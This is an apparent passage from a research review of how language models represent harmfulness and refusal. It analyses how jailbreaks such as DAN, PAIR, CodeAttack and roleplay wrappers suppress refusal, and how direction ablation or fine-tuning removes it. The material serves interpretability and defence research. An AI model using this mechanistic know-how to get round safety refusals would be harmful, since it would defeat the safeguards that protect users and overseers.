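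Zhao and colleagues defined the harmfulness direction as the difference between the two cluster centres at the last token of the request. On Llama-2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is only about 0.1, so the two are almost at right angles, but adding either one to harmless requests makes the model refuse them. A refusal after steering therefore can't show whether the added direction changed the model's assessment of the request or just made refusal more likely.

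### The reply inversion task

To separate these possibilities, Zhao and colleagues designed a task in which recognising harm calls for an agreeing word. They followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't. Their two worked examples show what happened when they steered the model:

| Request | No steering | Steering along the harmfulness direction | Adding the refusal direction |
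|---|---|---|---|
| Making a cake | "No" | "Certainly" (direction added) | "No" |
| Making a bomb | "Certainly" | "No" (direction subtracted) | "No" |

Adding the harmfulness direction to the cake request changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly". If the direction only made refusal more likely, it should have reinforced the "No", so this result is good evidence that the direction affects how the model assesses harm.

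The results for the refusal direction are harder to interpret. "No" is the expected answer to the cake request if the model's assessment hasn't changed, but also if the edit simply makes words of refusal more likely. Adding the refusal direction changed the answer to the bomb request from "Certainly" to "No". Taken literally, that would mean the model now classed bomb-making as harmless, which is an unlikely effect of strengthening refusal. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the direction directly triggers words with the meaning of refusal. That is plausible, but if so, the task can't measure the model's assessment of harm while the refusal direction is pushing it towards "No".

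*The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) adapts the task to individual attention heads. It scales a head's activations and checks whether the model's judgement of harmfulness changes, which helps distinguish heads that represent harmfulness from heads that carry out refusal.

*Knowing without Acting* (2026) also separates a "recognition axis" from an "execution axis". Changing the recognition axis altered how the model interpreted a request without triggering refusal, while removing the execution axis disabled refusal. Zhao and colleagues, however, found that their harmfulness direction made models refuse. The studies may have edited different directions or layers, so it is unclear how reliably a stronger harmfulness signal leads to refusal.

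*Knowing without Acting* proposes that the harmfulness and refusal signals are entangled in early layers and separate in deeper ones. Measurements in *HARC* partly support this, but the pattern differs between models. On Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions peaks at around layer 12 and then falls through the late layers. On Qwen2.5-7B, the similarity stays between 0.05 and 0.17 across most of the network and rises sharply at the end.

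### Jailbreaks that leave the harmfulness signal in place

Zhao and colleagues then scored jailbreak prompts by which cluster they were closer to at each position. On the whole, the prompts were closer to the accepting cluster just before the answer, though some were clearly closer to the harmful cluster at the end of the request.

Latent Guard, a detector that Zhao and colleagues built on the harmfulness signal, gives the best indication of how often this happens. It classifies a request by its position relative to the harmful and harmless clusters, using representations the model has already computed. If it flags a request, the software can cut off the answer.

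Latent Guard roughly matched or outperformed Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model fine-tuned to detect unsafe content, on prompts that had jailbroken the model through adversarial suffixes, persuasion or prompt templates. The largest reported difference was for persuasion prompts on Qwen2, where Latent Guard detected 75% and Llama Guard 3 detected 17.8%.

The model had answered all of those persuasion prompts, even though it still represented about three-quarters of them as harmful. It may not have recognised the harm in the other quarter, or the detector may have missed the signal. Latent Guard was also particularly good at recognising harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused, which suggests that it didn't catch harmful prompts just by flagging nearly everything.

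Fine-tuning gives separate evidence that a model can lose its refusal signal and keep its harmfulness signal. When Zhao and colleagues trained models to accept harmful instructions, the harmfulness signal hardly changed. The models learned to answer the requests but still represented them as harmful.

Jailbreaks differ in which of the two directions they affect. In the *HARC* measurements on Llama-3.1-8B, DAN lowered only the projection on the refusal direction, PAIR lowered only the projection on the harmfulness direction, and CodeAttack, which hides requests in code, lowered both. The differences are less distinct on Qwen2.5-7B, where DAN and PAIR prompts both have moderate to high projections on both directions.

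The PAIR result may also reflect wording more than harm. PAIR prompts have their most negative harmfulness projections at layers 0–4 and 28–32. The first range is suspiciously early, since *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* found almost no harm signal at the last token before about layer 8. The HARC researchers computed the harmfulness direction from AdvBench commands and ordinary UltraChat prompts, which differ in style as well as harmfulness. They suggest that PAIR's rewrites resemble educational or safety-minded writing. A rewrite could therefore score as harmless because of its style.

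### The same roleplay around harmful and harmless requests

Extra text can move a representation for reasons unrelated to harm. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, controlled for this by adding the same text to harmful and harmless requests. They took 520 harmful requests from AdvBench and 400 from HarmBench, another standard test set, and wrote a harmless counterpart for each with the same topic, grammatical form and output format.

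The experiment placed both requests inside the same roleplay wrapper, a fixed text that supplies a persona, a scenario and instructions for the answer. In tests with four wrappers and four open models, the average refusal rate on the harmful requests was 41% to 99% without a wrapper and 0% to 10% with one, depending on the model and benchmark.

Chowdhury and colleagues then measured how much of the original difference between harmful and harmless requests survived inside the wrapper. Let p be the average representation of the plain harmful requests minus that of the plain harmless ones, and let w be the same difference for the wrapped requests. The score is

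(w · p) / ‖p‖²

A score of 1 means that the wrapped difference extends as far in the original direction as the plain one, and a score of 0 means that it has no component in that direction. The published formula adds a small constant to the denominator to prevent division by zero. Chowdhury and colleagues call the score "harmfulness retention" when they compute it from the tokens of the request and "refusal transfer" when they use the template tokens just before the answer.

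Suppose p is (6, 8), so ‖p‖² is 100. If the wrapped difference is (4, 7), the score is (4 × 6 + 7 × 8)/100 = 0.80. If it is (2, 0), the score is 0.12, because the difference has shrunk from 10 units to 2 and changed direction.

The analysis covers only harmful requests that the model refused without the wrapper. It groups them by whether the wrapper reversed the refusal. The table shows scores averaged over the last quarter of the layers, with reversed refusals before the slash and refusals that held after it. The wrapper reversed all of Qwen3's refusals.

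| Benchmark and model | At the request | Just before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 / 0.83 | 0.14 / 0.30 |
| AdvBench, Gemma-2-9B | 0.80 / 0.74 | 0.11 / 0.26 |
| AdvBench, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.75 / 0.74 | 0.09 / 0.30 |
| AdvBench, Qwen3-14B | 0.76 / none | 0.07 / none |
| HarmBench, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.85 / 0.85 | 0.25 / 0.40 |
| HarmBench, Gemma-2-9B | 0.83 / 0.77 | 0.17 / 0.35 |
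| HarmBench, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.79 / 0.76 | 0.18 / 0.36 |
| HarmBench, Qwen3-14B | 0.88 / none | 0.09 / none |

In three models, the wrapper reversed the refusal for some AdvBench requests but not for others. When it reversed the refusal, 75% to 80% of the difference remained at the request, but only 9% to 14% remained just before the answer. When the refusal held, 26% to 30% remained just before the answer.

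The score at the request does little to predict the outcome, and on Gemma and Qwen2.5 it is slightly higher for reversed refusals. The score just before the answer is lower for reversed refusals in all six comparisons. Most of that decline comes from a smaller difference between harmful and harmless requests. On Llama with AdvBench, the length of this difference for wrapped requests was 99% of its length for plain requests when measured at the request, but only 29% just before the answer.

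However, most of the drop occurs whether or not the jailbreak works. When the model still refused, about 70% of the original difference on AdvBench was gone by the start of the answer. This also suggests that the template tokens encode more than the decision to refuse. In these cases, the model refuses the harmful request with or without the wrapper and answers nearly all the wrapped harmless ones, so if the tokens encoded only that decision, most of the difference should have remained.

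### Limits of the roleplay measurements

Part of the contrast between the two positions arises because tokens draw only on earlier ones. Instructions placed after the request can therefore change the representations just before the answer but not those of the request itself. The persona and the start of the scenario come before the request and could have changed its representations, so the high scores at the request still provide some information.

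A smaller difference also doesn't show whether the harmful requests became more like the harmless ones or the reverse. The reverse is realistic because the wrappers themselves seem to elicit harmful material. In tests with two of the full wrappers, the judge labelled 22% to 33% of the answers to harmless requests as harmful on Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5. The wrapper may therefore make all requests look alike just before the answer without making any of them look harmless.

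The Llama and Qwen comparisons are also flawed because the plain prompts included a standard system message and the wrapped prompts did not. Gemma's template doesn't accept system messages, so neither kind of prompt had one, yet Gemma shows the same pattern. The missing message is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result.

Some groups are also very small. One wrapper reversed Llama's refusals on 453 AdvBench requests and left only four in place. Chowdhury and colleagues repeated the analysis with a plain difference computed from separate requests, and left out wrappers with few held refusals. The gap between reversed and held refusals persisted on both benchmarks.

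### Repairing the difference before the answer

Chowdhury and colleagues tested whether these late representations affect refusal by adding the missing difference, p − w, to wrapped harmful requests at the template tokens of a single layer. With the best settings, this edit restored refusal in every case on Llama and in 71% to 100% of cases on Gemma and Qwen2.5, depending on the wrapper and benchmark. The opposite edit weakened the component along p in plain harmful requests and stopped the model from refusing in up to 96.8% of cases.

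This is strong evidence that the representations just before the answer can control refusal, but weaker evidence that the lost difference explains the jailbreak. The best repairs on these models added between 1.5 and 3 times the missing difference, so they did more than undo the loss. The strongest results from the opposite edit likewise came from reversing the component rather than removing it. Chowdhury and colleagues computed the edits from the same requests they tested them on, and they describe this part of the work as exploratory.

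The repair didn't always work. On Qwen3, it raised refusal of AdvBench requests by 99 to 100 percentage points with two of the jailbreak wrappers, but by only 0.2 points with another. That wrapper may have depended on something the repair didn't restore, although Chowdhury and colleagues tried the repair at only one strength on this model.

In another experiment, Chowdhury and colleagues measured how adding the scenario, one part of the wrapper, changed the average representation just before the answer. The prompts they compared included the answer instructions but not the persona. They then shifted the representations in the opposite direction. Harmful compliance on AdvBench fell by 54.5 points on Llama and 71.7 points on Gemma, but refusal of the harmless counterparts rose by 33.5 points on Llama and 87.4 points on Gemma.

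On Gemma, the edit made the model refuse almost everything. It blocked the jailbreak without restoring the distinction between harmful and harmless requests. The same could be true of Li and colleagues' safety patterns.

### Attention heads that carry the effect

Chowdhury and colleagues looked for the source of the effect in Llama-3.1-8B, using one wrapper without its persona. They ran each request with and without the scenario, then copied the outputs of selected attention heads from the run without the scenario into the run with it. Replacing the outputs of three heads in layer 15 lowered harmful compliance by 56.2 points (95% interval 49.6 to 62.6) on 258 requests. Replacing those of randomly chosen heads did not have a comparable effect.

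The answer instructions acted through different parts of the model. With these instructions, replacing the MLP output in layer 10 lowered compliance the most, by 33.3 points. Replacing three attention heads in layer 12 lowered it by 29.5 points.

Copying in the opposite direction had less effect. Replacing the layer 15 heads' outputs with those from the run with the scenario raised harmful compliance by 20.5 points, while doing the same for the layer 12 heads raised it by only 1.2 points. The scenario's effect therefore depends heavily on the layer 15 heads, but copying their outputs alone doesn't reproduce most of it.

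It is also unclear what these heads represent. They may distinguish an instruction to act out an activity from an instruction to analyse it, since copying their outputs from the acting version into the analysis version reduced harmful compliance by 44 to 59 points. But copying between different wordings of the analysis instruction also changed compliance, so the heads might respond to wording instead.

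None of these tests shows that the heads work by shrinking the difference between harmful and harmless requests, and Chowdhury and colleagues don't claim that they do. At least 230 of the 258 requests had also appeared in earlier analyses that could have influenced the choice of layers. The result is best taken as evidence that particular heads matter to one roleplay jailbreak on one model.

### Training harmfulness and refusal to rise together

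If some jailbreaks work because the harmfulness signal fails to trigger refusal, strengthening the link should make them fail. *HARC*, short for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling, tests this with additional training. Let a be the cosine similarity between the representation at the end of the request and the harmfulness direction. Let b be the equivalent figure for the refusal direction at a post-instruction token. For each harmful prompt, the training penalty is

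max(0, 0.5 − a) + max(0, 0.5 − b)

A harmful prompt with a harmfulness signal of 0.6 and a refusal signal of 0.1 gets a penalty of 0 for the first signal and 0.4 for the second, so training pushes its refusal signal up. For harmless prompts, the penalty applies whenever either signal is above zero.

The researchers also apply the same kind of penalty to the first 32 tokens of the answer, because the harmfulness signal can return while the model is writing a harmful answer, even if it was absent from the prompt. Two further terms train the model to give written refusals to harmful prompts and to respond to harmless ones much as it did before.

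The table shows the average harm of the answers before and after training. A judge rated each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers rescaled the average to run from 0 to 1. They call the result an attack success rate, but it isn't the share of requests that succeeded.

| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR (rewriting) | 0.47 → 0.06 | 0.75 → 0.14 |
| PAP (persuasion) | 0.66 → 0.01 | 0.73 → 0.04 |
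| DeepInception (fiction) | 0.25 → 0.01 | 0.64 → 0.01 |
| CodeAttack (code) | 0.35 → 0.29 | 0.42 → 0.34 |

Training greatly weakened three of the attacks but had much less effect on CodeAttack. The refusal rate on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that can trigger mistaken refusals, fell from 11% to 4% for Llama and from 9% to 3% for Qwen, so the models had not simply learned to refuse more. Average scores on general ability tests hardly changed.

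The positions of the prompts fit the proposed explanation. After training, PAIR prompts moved into the region of plain harmful requests, where the harmfulness and refusal signals are both active. CodeAttack prompts stayed near the harmless prompts and mostly still succeeded as jailbreaks. In the original models, code-based prompts produced almost no harmfulness or refusal signal, so training had little to strengthen.

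However, only PAIR and CodeAttack appear in both the map of prompt positions and the tests of harm. DAN best fits the idea of a harmfulness signal that fails to trigger refusal. Its prompts also moved into the harmful region, but the researchers didn't report whether DAN stopped working.

The other parts of the training also produced much of the improvement. Average harm across PAIR, PAP and CodeAttack fell on Llama from 0.49 to 0.23 without the penalties on the two signals, and to 0.12 with them. On Qwen, it fell from 0.63 to 0.40 without the penalties and to 0.17 with them. The penalties account for about 30% of the reduction on Llama and half of it on Qwen.

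HARC's comparison lacks a control that applies the same penalties to two random directions, so it doesn't show whether these particular directions matter. The penalty also rewards the two signals, a and b, separately, without directly linking them. The results show that training both signals helps, but not that the trained model refuses because it has recognised harm.

On larger models, the method also reduced average harm across the four attacks, from 0.62 to 0.06 on Llama-3.1-70B and from 0.52 to 0.15 on Qwen2.5-72B. However, Qwen2.5-72B's refusal rate on CoCoNot, another test of over-refusal, rose from 3% to 15%.

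HARC's protection is fragile if an attacker can retrain the model. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on about 160 harmful examples removed it. The researchers did not test attacks designed to defeat HARC, so its results against existing attacks may overstate how well it would work in practice.

### What the acceptance direction records

Lin and colleagues measured the acceptance direction at the last token of the input, where Zhao and colleagues found that prompts cluster by whether the model will refuse or comply. The acceptance direction is also computed much like HARC's refusal direction, but with the opposite sign. It is therefore better understood as pointing away from refusal than as pointing from harmful to harmless.

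This changes how to interpret the distances between successful and failed jailbreaks. Prompts that the model is about to answer should be farther along such a direction than prompts it is about to refuse, however the jailbreak works. A persona prompt such as DAN could move far toward acceptance even while the model still represents the request as harmful.

But the last token must encode more than the decision. Failed PAIR prompts on Llama-2-7b and plain harmful commands on Vicuna were both more than halfway to the harmless centre, although off-topic answers and differences in format may explain part of this. Successful PAIR prompts on Llama-3.1-8B are another exception because they still activate HARC's refusal direction. The last token probably mixes the coming decision, the prompt's style and some information about harm, in proportions that vary between models and attacks.

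The acceptance direction could still be part of how jailbreaks work. Arditi and colleagues showed that weakening a closely related direction stops models from refusing, so a prompt that moves towards acceptance may succeed for that reason. But its success wouldn't show that the model mistook a harmful request for a harmless one. That explanation may be true of CodeAttack, but it doesn't fit DAN or most of the persuasion prompts that worked on Qwen2.

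Researchers could help settle the question by also measuring Lin and colleagues' successful and failed prompts at the end of the user's message. If the jailbreaks disguise harm, the successful prompts should already be closer to the harmless ones at that point than the failed ones are. If they mainly weaken refusal, this difference should appear only at the post-instruction tokens. For suffix attacks, the measurement would have to be taken after the suffix.

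## Whether all jailbreaks and refusals share one direction

Lin and colleagues hypothesize that every successful jailbreak works by moving the prompt towards acceptance. If so, jailbreaks that look nothing alike should change a model in much the same way, and a direction computed from one kind of refusal or attack should work on the others. Alternatively, refusal may depend on several mechanisms, and different jailbreaks may interfere with different ones. A single direction would then be an average over those mechanisms.

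Jailbreaks can all align with their average direction even when they don't share a mechanism. Suppose half of all jailbreaks move a prompt by (6, 0) and the other half by (0, 6). The two moves are at right angles, but their average, (3, 3), has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each. Measurements of real jailbreaks are consistent with either a shared mechanism or separate ones. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* found that the vectors for different types of jailbreak overlapped only partly, but that subtracting the vector for one type also weakened other types of jailbreak.

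### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to safety. A request may be incomplete, require an ability the model lacks, or treat the model as a person. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal, seven about safety or content policy and four about the model's abilities or unclear requests. For each category, they computed the difference in means between 32 prompts that called for refusal and 32 harmless ones.

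On Gemma-2-9B, Joad and colleagues describe cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 between directions as typical, but only about a third of the pairs were in that range. Similarities ranged from −0.06, almost a right angle, to 0.92 between crime and hate speech. Directions from separate samples of the same category had average similarities of 0.96 or more, so the small samples don't explain the differences. In the published figures, the average is 0.71 among the seven safety categories, 0.64 among the other four and 0.42 between the two groups.

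Some of this pattern may come from a style shared by prompts in the same dataset. All four non-safety categories come from CoCoNot, and so does one of the safety categories. That safety category has an average similarity of 0.64 with the non-safety categories, compared with 0.38 for the six safety categories from other datasets.

Son and colleagues largely avoided this problem by pairing each refused request with a minimally edited one that the model answers. They compared the direction for refusing unsafe requests with the direction for refusing questions that the model can't know the answer to. In six models, the similarity was 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where it was highest. Choosing that layer biases the figures upward, but they are so far above 0.42 that differences between prompts probably account for part of the spread that Joad and colleagues found.

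Even with matched prompts, the two kinds of refusal overlap only partly. A probe trained to separate unsafe requests from their controls also separated unanswerable questions from their controls, with 80% to 86% accuracy. A probe trained on the unanswerable questions was only 58% to 63% accurate on the unsafe requests, where guessing would score 50%. The second probe seems to have learned cues specific to unanswerable questions instead of what the two kinds of refusal share.

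### How distinct directions can act as one control

Joad and colleagues also added each of their 11 directions to the model while it responded to 200 prompts, chosen so that the unedited model refused half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. At the highest strength on Gemma, every direction made the model refuse at least 92% of each kind, which they compare to turning a single knob.

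This is possible because different directions can share a component. In a simplified two-dimensional example, the horizontal axis controls whether a model refuses and the vertical axis controls the reason it gives. The directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) have a cosine similarity of 0.28, but adding five units of either one moves the model four units towards refusal. The model refuses in both cases but gives different reasons.

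The wording of Gemma's refusals is consistent with this. When Joad and colleagues added the direction for requests that treat the model as human, every refusal they classified cited the model's nature or limited abilities. When they added the hate speech direction instead, 72% cited safety or ethics. The effect was weaker on Llama-3-8B, whose refusals most often gave safety reasons even with the first direction.

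The near-identical behaviour also depends on the strength of the edit. At 30% of the highest strength, all 11 directions made Gemma refuse between 91% and 99% of the harmful prompts, but the safety directions made it refuse 56% to 82% of the harmless prompts and the non-safety directions only 38% to 40%. The non-safety figures are below the unedited model's 50%, which is odd for a push towards refusal, so the gap between the two groups is more informative than the levels. The gap could arise because directions with a smaller shared component need more strength to have the same effect. On Qwen-7B, adding the direction for incomplete requests had no effect, leaving refusal at 50% for harmful prompts and 47% for harmless ones.

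To look for the shared component, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a representation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. For a representation x, it computes

f = φ(Wₑx + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

The first line turns x into a list of feature strengths, f, and the second rebuilds an approximation, x̂, from them. The function φ sets weak features to zero. The matrices Wₑ and W_d and the offsets bₑ and b_d are learned through training that rewards accurate reconstructions using few features. Each feature has its own direction in the model's representation space, and researchers interpret it by looking at the texts that activate it most. One feature in this study activated on requests for drawings of scenery.

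For each category, Joad and colleagues ranked the 16,384 features at each of three layers by how much more often they were active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. Any two categories shared at least 731 of their top 1,000 features at every layer tested. The rest were more specific to particular topics or styles of refusal. The directions may therefore be different mixtures of largely the same features.

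The overlap is less meaningful than its size suggests. Few features are active on any one prompt, so a list of 1,000 may include many that are almost never active in either set of prompts. These features would have nearly equal scores, and if the ranking broke ties in the same order each time, they would appear in every list.

Son and colleagues found a similar division by checking which words the directions make more likely in the final layer of a further-trained Llama model. The part common to both kinds of refusal made words such as "sorry" and "regret" more likely and "yes" and "sure" less likely. The difference between the two directions separated words about availability from words about law and privacy, and it became pronounced only in the last layers. The researchers suggest that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies the reason.

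### What remains after ablation

Steering shows that many directions can cause refusal. To test whether refusal depends on only one, Joad and colleagues ablated a single direction derived from safety refusals and tested each category of request separately. Before the ablation, Gemma refused all 47 of the harmful or unsuitable requests in each category. Afterward, it still refused 0% to 15% in the safety categories and 34% to 45% in the non-safety categories. Across their three models, they report that roughly 30% to 50% of non-safety refusals remained, and they conclude that these refusals have additional components.

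The Gemma results also show that the two groups have much in common, since removing a safety direction eliminated more than half of the non-safety refusals. The figures for Llama and Qwen are harder to interpret because Joad and colleagues selected requests that Gemma refused, and the other two models might not have refused all of them to begin with. The division between safety and non-safety refusals was also less clear on Llama, which still refused 43% of CoCoNot's safety requests.

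The remaining refusals may not need a second mechanism. In the two-axis example, suppose a prompt is at (10, 0), 10 units towards refusal, and a researcher ablates the slightly wrong direction (0.8, 0.6). The projection is 8, so the edit subtracts (6.4, 4.8) and leaves 3.6 of the original 10 units on the refusal axis. When adding a direction, a researcher can make up for this error by increasing the strength, but ablation has no strength to increase. One shared axis, measured imprecisely, could therefore explain why many directions steer well but few ablate well.

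Another ablation experiment supports this explanation. When Joad and colleagues ablated the directions for individual categories on Gemma, each stopped between 0% and 14% of refusals on prompts pooled from all the categories. They interpret this as poor transfer between categories. But the direction for WildGuardMix, a safety dataset, stopped only 2% of refusals, while a direction from another selection of WildGuardMix prompts stopped 76%. Because both directions came from the same dataset and model, the difference more likely comes from how well each was estimated than from separate refusal mechanisms.

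Mixing prompts from different categories helped, but not reliably. Directions derived from equal numbers of prompts in all 11 categories stopped an average of 35% to 46% of refusals, depending on the model. The best direction for each model stopped 70% to 87%. A single direction can remove most refusals of many kinds, but it isn't easy to find, and none of those tested removed all refusals.

### Cones of refusal directions

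Instead of computing a refusal direction as a difference in means, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, optimised a vector for its effects. Adding it was meant to make a model refuse harmless requests, while ablating it was meant to make the model answer harmful ones and leave its answers to harmless ones unchanged. Ablating the optimised vector lowered seven models' scores on a truthfulness test by 1.8 to 4.4 percentage points, compared with 3.0 to 8.3 for the difference in means.

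They then looked for whole sets of such directions. A cone, in this sense, contains every direction that can be made by adding non-negative amounts of a few basis vectors at right angles to each other:

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ ≥ 0 and at least one above 0

With the basis vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cone is a quarter of the plane. It contains (0.6, 0.8) but not (−0.6, 0.8), which uses a negative amount of the first vector. The cone excludes negative amounts because subtracting a refusal direction makes refusal less likely, and every direction in a refusal cone should control refusal.

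Wollschläger and colleagues tested each cone by drawing 256 directions from it and ablating them one at a time. They report cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. The weakest directions became much less effective as the number of dimensions grew, especially in small models. On Gemma-2-2B, performance dropped significantly beyond four dimensions.

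A cone alone is weak evidence of several mechanisms. Even if a model had only one true refusal direction, many other directions would overlap with it and have some of its effect. In a five-dimensional cone centred on the true direction, a randomly drawn direction would have an average cosine similarity of about 0.84 with the centre, while the basis vectors, which lie at the edges, would have a similarity of only 0.45. Directions near the edges would therefore have the weakest effect. This broadly matches Wollschläger and colleagues' observation that the basis vectors tended to degrade first.

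Two refusal directions can be at right angles and still affect each other. In Gemma-2-2B, ablating one of two such directions weakened the other in the later layers. Those layers compute their output from the edited representation, so an edit along one direction can change their output along another.

Wollschläger and colleagues therefore introduced a stricter test, called representational independence. Two directions pass if ablating either one doesn't change the cosine similarity between the model's representations and the other direction at any layer considered. They searched for refusal directions that were nearly independent of the difference-in-means direction and of each other, and found several in each model. Ablating these directions one at a time made the models answer harmful requests far more often than ablating random vectors did, although each new direction tended to be weaker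 than the last.

On Gemma-2-2B, the success rate rose with each additional independent direction ablated, and with four it exceeded the rate from ablating the difference in means. Ablating several differences in means from different layers brought no such gain. This is the study's best evidence that refusal has several parts, because removing more versions of a single signal should have added little.

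However, the directions may not correspond to different reasons for refusing. Wollschläger and colleagues optimised all of them towards the same example answers, which they had produced by adding or ablating the difference in means. They acknowledge that using the same targets may limit how distinct the mechanisms are. The directions could be disrupting one process at different points.

It is also unclear whether jailbreaks use these directions. When Wollschläger and colleagues rewarded a suffix search for suppressing one of the independent directions, the suffixes suppressed it strongly and succeeded 36% of the time, about as often as ablating it directly. This shows that text can suppress the direction, but the search was rewarded for doing so, and also for its usual objective of getting an agreeing answer. Measuring the independent directions in ordinary jailbreaks made with many different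 methods would be more informative. If each method suppressed a different direction, that would be good evidence for separate mechanisms.

### Predicting success on unfamiliar attacks

If all attacks rely on the same change, a probe trained to recognise jailbreak success on some of them should also recognise it on the rest. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, using five open models and the attacks from 35 methods that Kumar and Ahuja later used. Their probes read the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

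On new prompts from attacks seen in training, the probes were more than 80% accurate for three models and at least 70% accurate for the other two, compared with 50% for guessing. Kirch and colleagues then trained the probes ten times on the ten most successful attacks, leaving out a different attack each time. On the omitted attack, accuracy was often below chance and typically averaged less than 70%. Only the Mistral model, which had no explicit safety fine-tuning, had consistently better results. They conclude that different attacks exploit different features.

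The probes may instead have learned to recognise the attack methods. Success rates varied widely between methods. On the Mistral model, for instance, the median method succeeded 26% of the time and the best more than 90%. A probe could score well on familiar attacks by identifying the method and predicting its usual result, but this wouldn't help with a method missing from its training data. The probes could therefore fail to transfer even if all the attacks worked through one direction, although the same failure would be expected if the attacks worked through several mechanisms. Kirch and colleagues caution that there may be universal features their probes didn't capture.

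They also compared linear probes, which can use only a single direction, with small neural networks, which can combine features in more complicated ways. The networks had no reliable advantage on unfamiliar attacks, but they transferred better from one layer to another. Edits guided by one type of network, an MLP, changed the models' compliance more than edits guided by linear probes, with little loss of general ability.

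Kirch and colleagues take this as evidence that the features behind jailbreak success are non-linear. They may be right, but the two kinds of edit differ in more than whether the probe is linear. The linear edit adds the same vector to every representation, while the network's edit adjusts each representation separately until the network's prediction changes. Some of the network edit's advantage could come from this separate adjustment, even if the underlying feature were a direction.

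Directions were more similar in other comparisons. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* computed its direction from refused to jailbroken inputs on three datasets for LLaVA-1.5-7B. A defence that removes movement along the direction worked almost equally well with all three, and replacing the original dataset with either of the others changed the attacks' success rates by at most 1.7 percentage points. Directions computed from one category of harm, such as violence, also worked on other categories, such as financial harm. These experiments varied the source and subject of the requests, so they provide less evidence about whether different ways of attacking a model share a direction.

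Jailbreaks may share a loss of attention to the harmful request rather than a direction. *Attention Slipping* (2025) reports that models pay less attention to the request as an attack takes effect. The researchers masked different amounts of the text added by GCG, AutoDAN and an attack that fills the prompt with many examples. On four models, success rose as less of the text was masked, and attention to the request fell with all three attacks. This fits findings by Arditi et al. and Ben-Tov et al. about suffixes that draw attention to themselves. But masking changes the whole attack, so the loss of attention could accompany success without causing it.

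Plots of jailbreak prompts can't settle whether all jailbreaks share one direction. *TERM* (2026) plotted the representations of several families of jailbreak in Llama-3.1-8B and found them scattered over different regions, some of which overlapped with harmless prompts. The plots use t-SNE, which is designed to keep similar points together but doesn't preserve directions or large distances. Jailbreaks could start from different places, all move in the same direction, and still look scattered. The paper treats the plots as qualitative.

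### Explaining one jailbreak at a time

A global explanation applies to all jailbreaks, while a local explanation covers one successful prompt and can differ between prompts. Kumar and Ahuja designed their repair method, LOCA, to find local explanations.

LOCA copies feature values from the refused plain request into the run on its jailbroken version. It first pairs each token of the jailbreak with a token of the plain request. The two prompts usually differ in length, so LOCA repeats or skips tokens of the plain request until the lengths match. The post-instruction tokens are the same in both prompts, so they need no adjustment.

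The features come from a sparse autoencoder. Trying every combination of feature and token would take too long, so LOCA estimates the effect of each edit with a formula:

estimated effect = [∇KL · v] × [(hₒ − hⱼ) · v]

Here v is the feature's direction, and hₒ and hⱼ are the representations of the paired tokens in the plain request and the jailbreak. KL measures how far the jailbreak's first-token probabilities are from the refusal's, and is zero when they are identical. The first bracket estimates how fast KL changes as the representation moves along v, and the second is how far the edit would move it. If KL falls by 0.4 per unit and the edit would move the representation 2 units, the estimated effect is −0.8.

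LOCA makes the edit with the largest estimated drop and then recalculates. In the AutoDAN example described earlier, KL was 0.77 after the first edit. After the second, KL was 0.04 and the model's first word became that of a refusal.

At the layers where it worked reliably, LOCA needed an average of six to eight edits on Llama-3.1-8B, about ten on Qwen3-8B and twelve on Gemma-2-2B. The two earlier methods, which often failed after 20 edits, average part of their estimate over all the tokens and choose every edit at the start. LOCA's results also got worse when Kumar and Ahuja removed the parts that differ from those methods in these two ways, so both the location of an edit and the edits made before it matter.

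The tokens that mattered changed with depth. At layer 3 of Llama, LOCA mostly edited tokens in the user's message, words and punctuation alike. At layer 7, its edits were split fairly evenly between the message and the template. By layer 15, it mostly edited the post-instruction tokens, along with some punctuation in the message. The pattern on Gemma-2-2B was similar. These results suggest that early layers extract the meaning of the request from the message's own tokens, and that this information is then gathered at the template tokens and punctuation.

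LOCA worked just as well when Kumar and Ahuja paired the tokens of the two messages at random, which casts doubt on how specific its explanations are. They suspect that most tokens in the plain request carry similar safety information. If so, some edits may be copying a general sign of harm from the plain request instead of undoing the jailbreak's effect on the specific token being edited.

Relying on the first word is another weakness, because in about 10% of the successful Llama attacks the jailbroken answer began with the same word as the original refusal, which leaves LOCA almost nothing to correct. Kumar and Ahuja also had a judge read the whole answer after 20 edits for a sample of 50 attacks, and LOCA again prevented more jailbreaks than the earlier methods.

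LOCA's results don't yet show that different jailbreaks need different explanations. Several features at several tokens could all contribute to one refusal direction, so six edits need not mean six mechanisms. Kumar and Ahuja interpret the edits in detail for only one prompt. To find out whether the explanations differ, researchers would have to compare the edits for many jailbreaks and check whether the same features recur within and across jailbreak methods.

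### What survives of the single-direction account

The single-direction account's claim about controlling refusals has held up much better than its claim about jailbreaks. In most of the models tested, one well-chosen direction can switch most safety refusals on or off. It also affects many refusals unrelated to safety. The independent directions suggest it isn't the only control, but they don't make it less effective.

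The claim that every jailbreak works by moving a prompt along this direction is too strong. The clearest evidence against it is *HARC*'s comparison of attacks on Llama-3.1-8B. Successful PAIR prompts lost the harmfulness signal but kept the refusal signal, while DAN prompts lost the refusal signal and kept the harmfulness signal. No single direction describes both changes well. The failed transfer of the probes and the scattered plots are also evidence against the claim, but much weaker.

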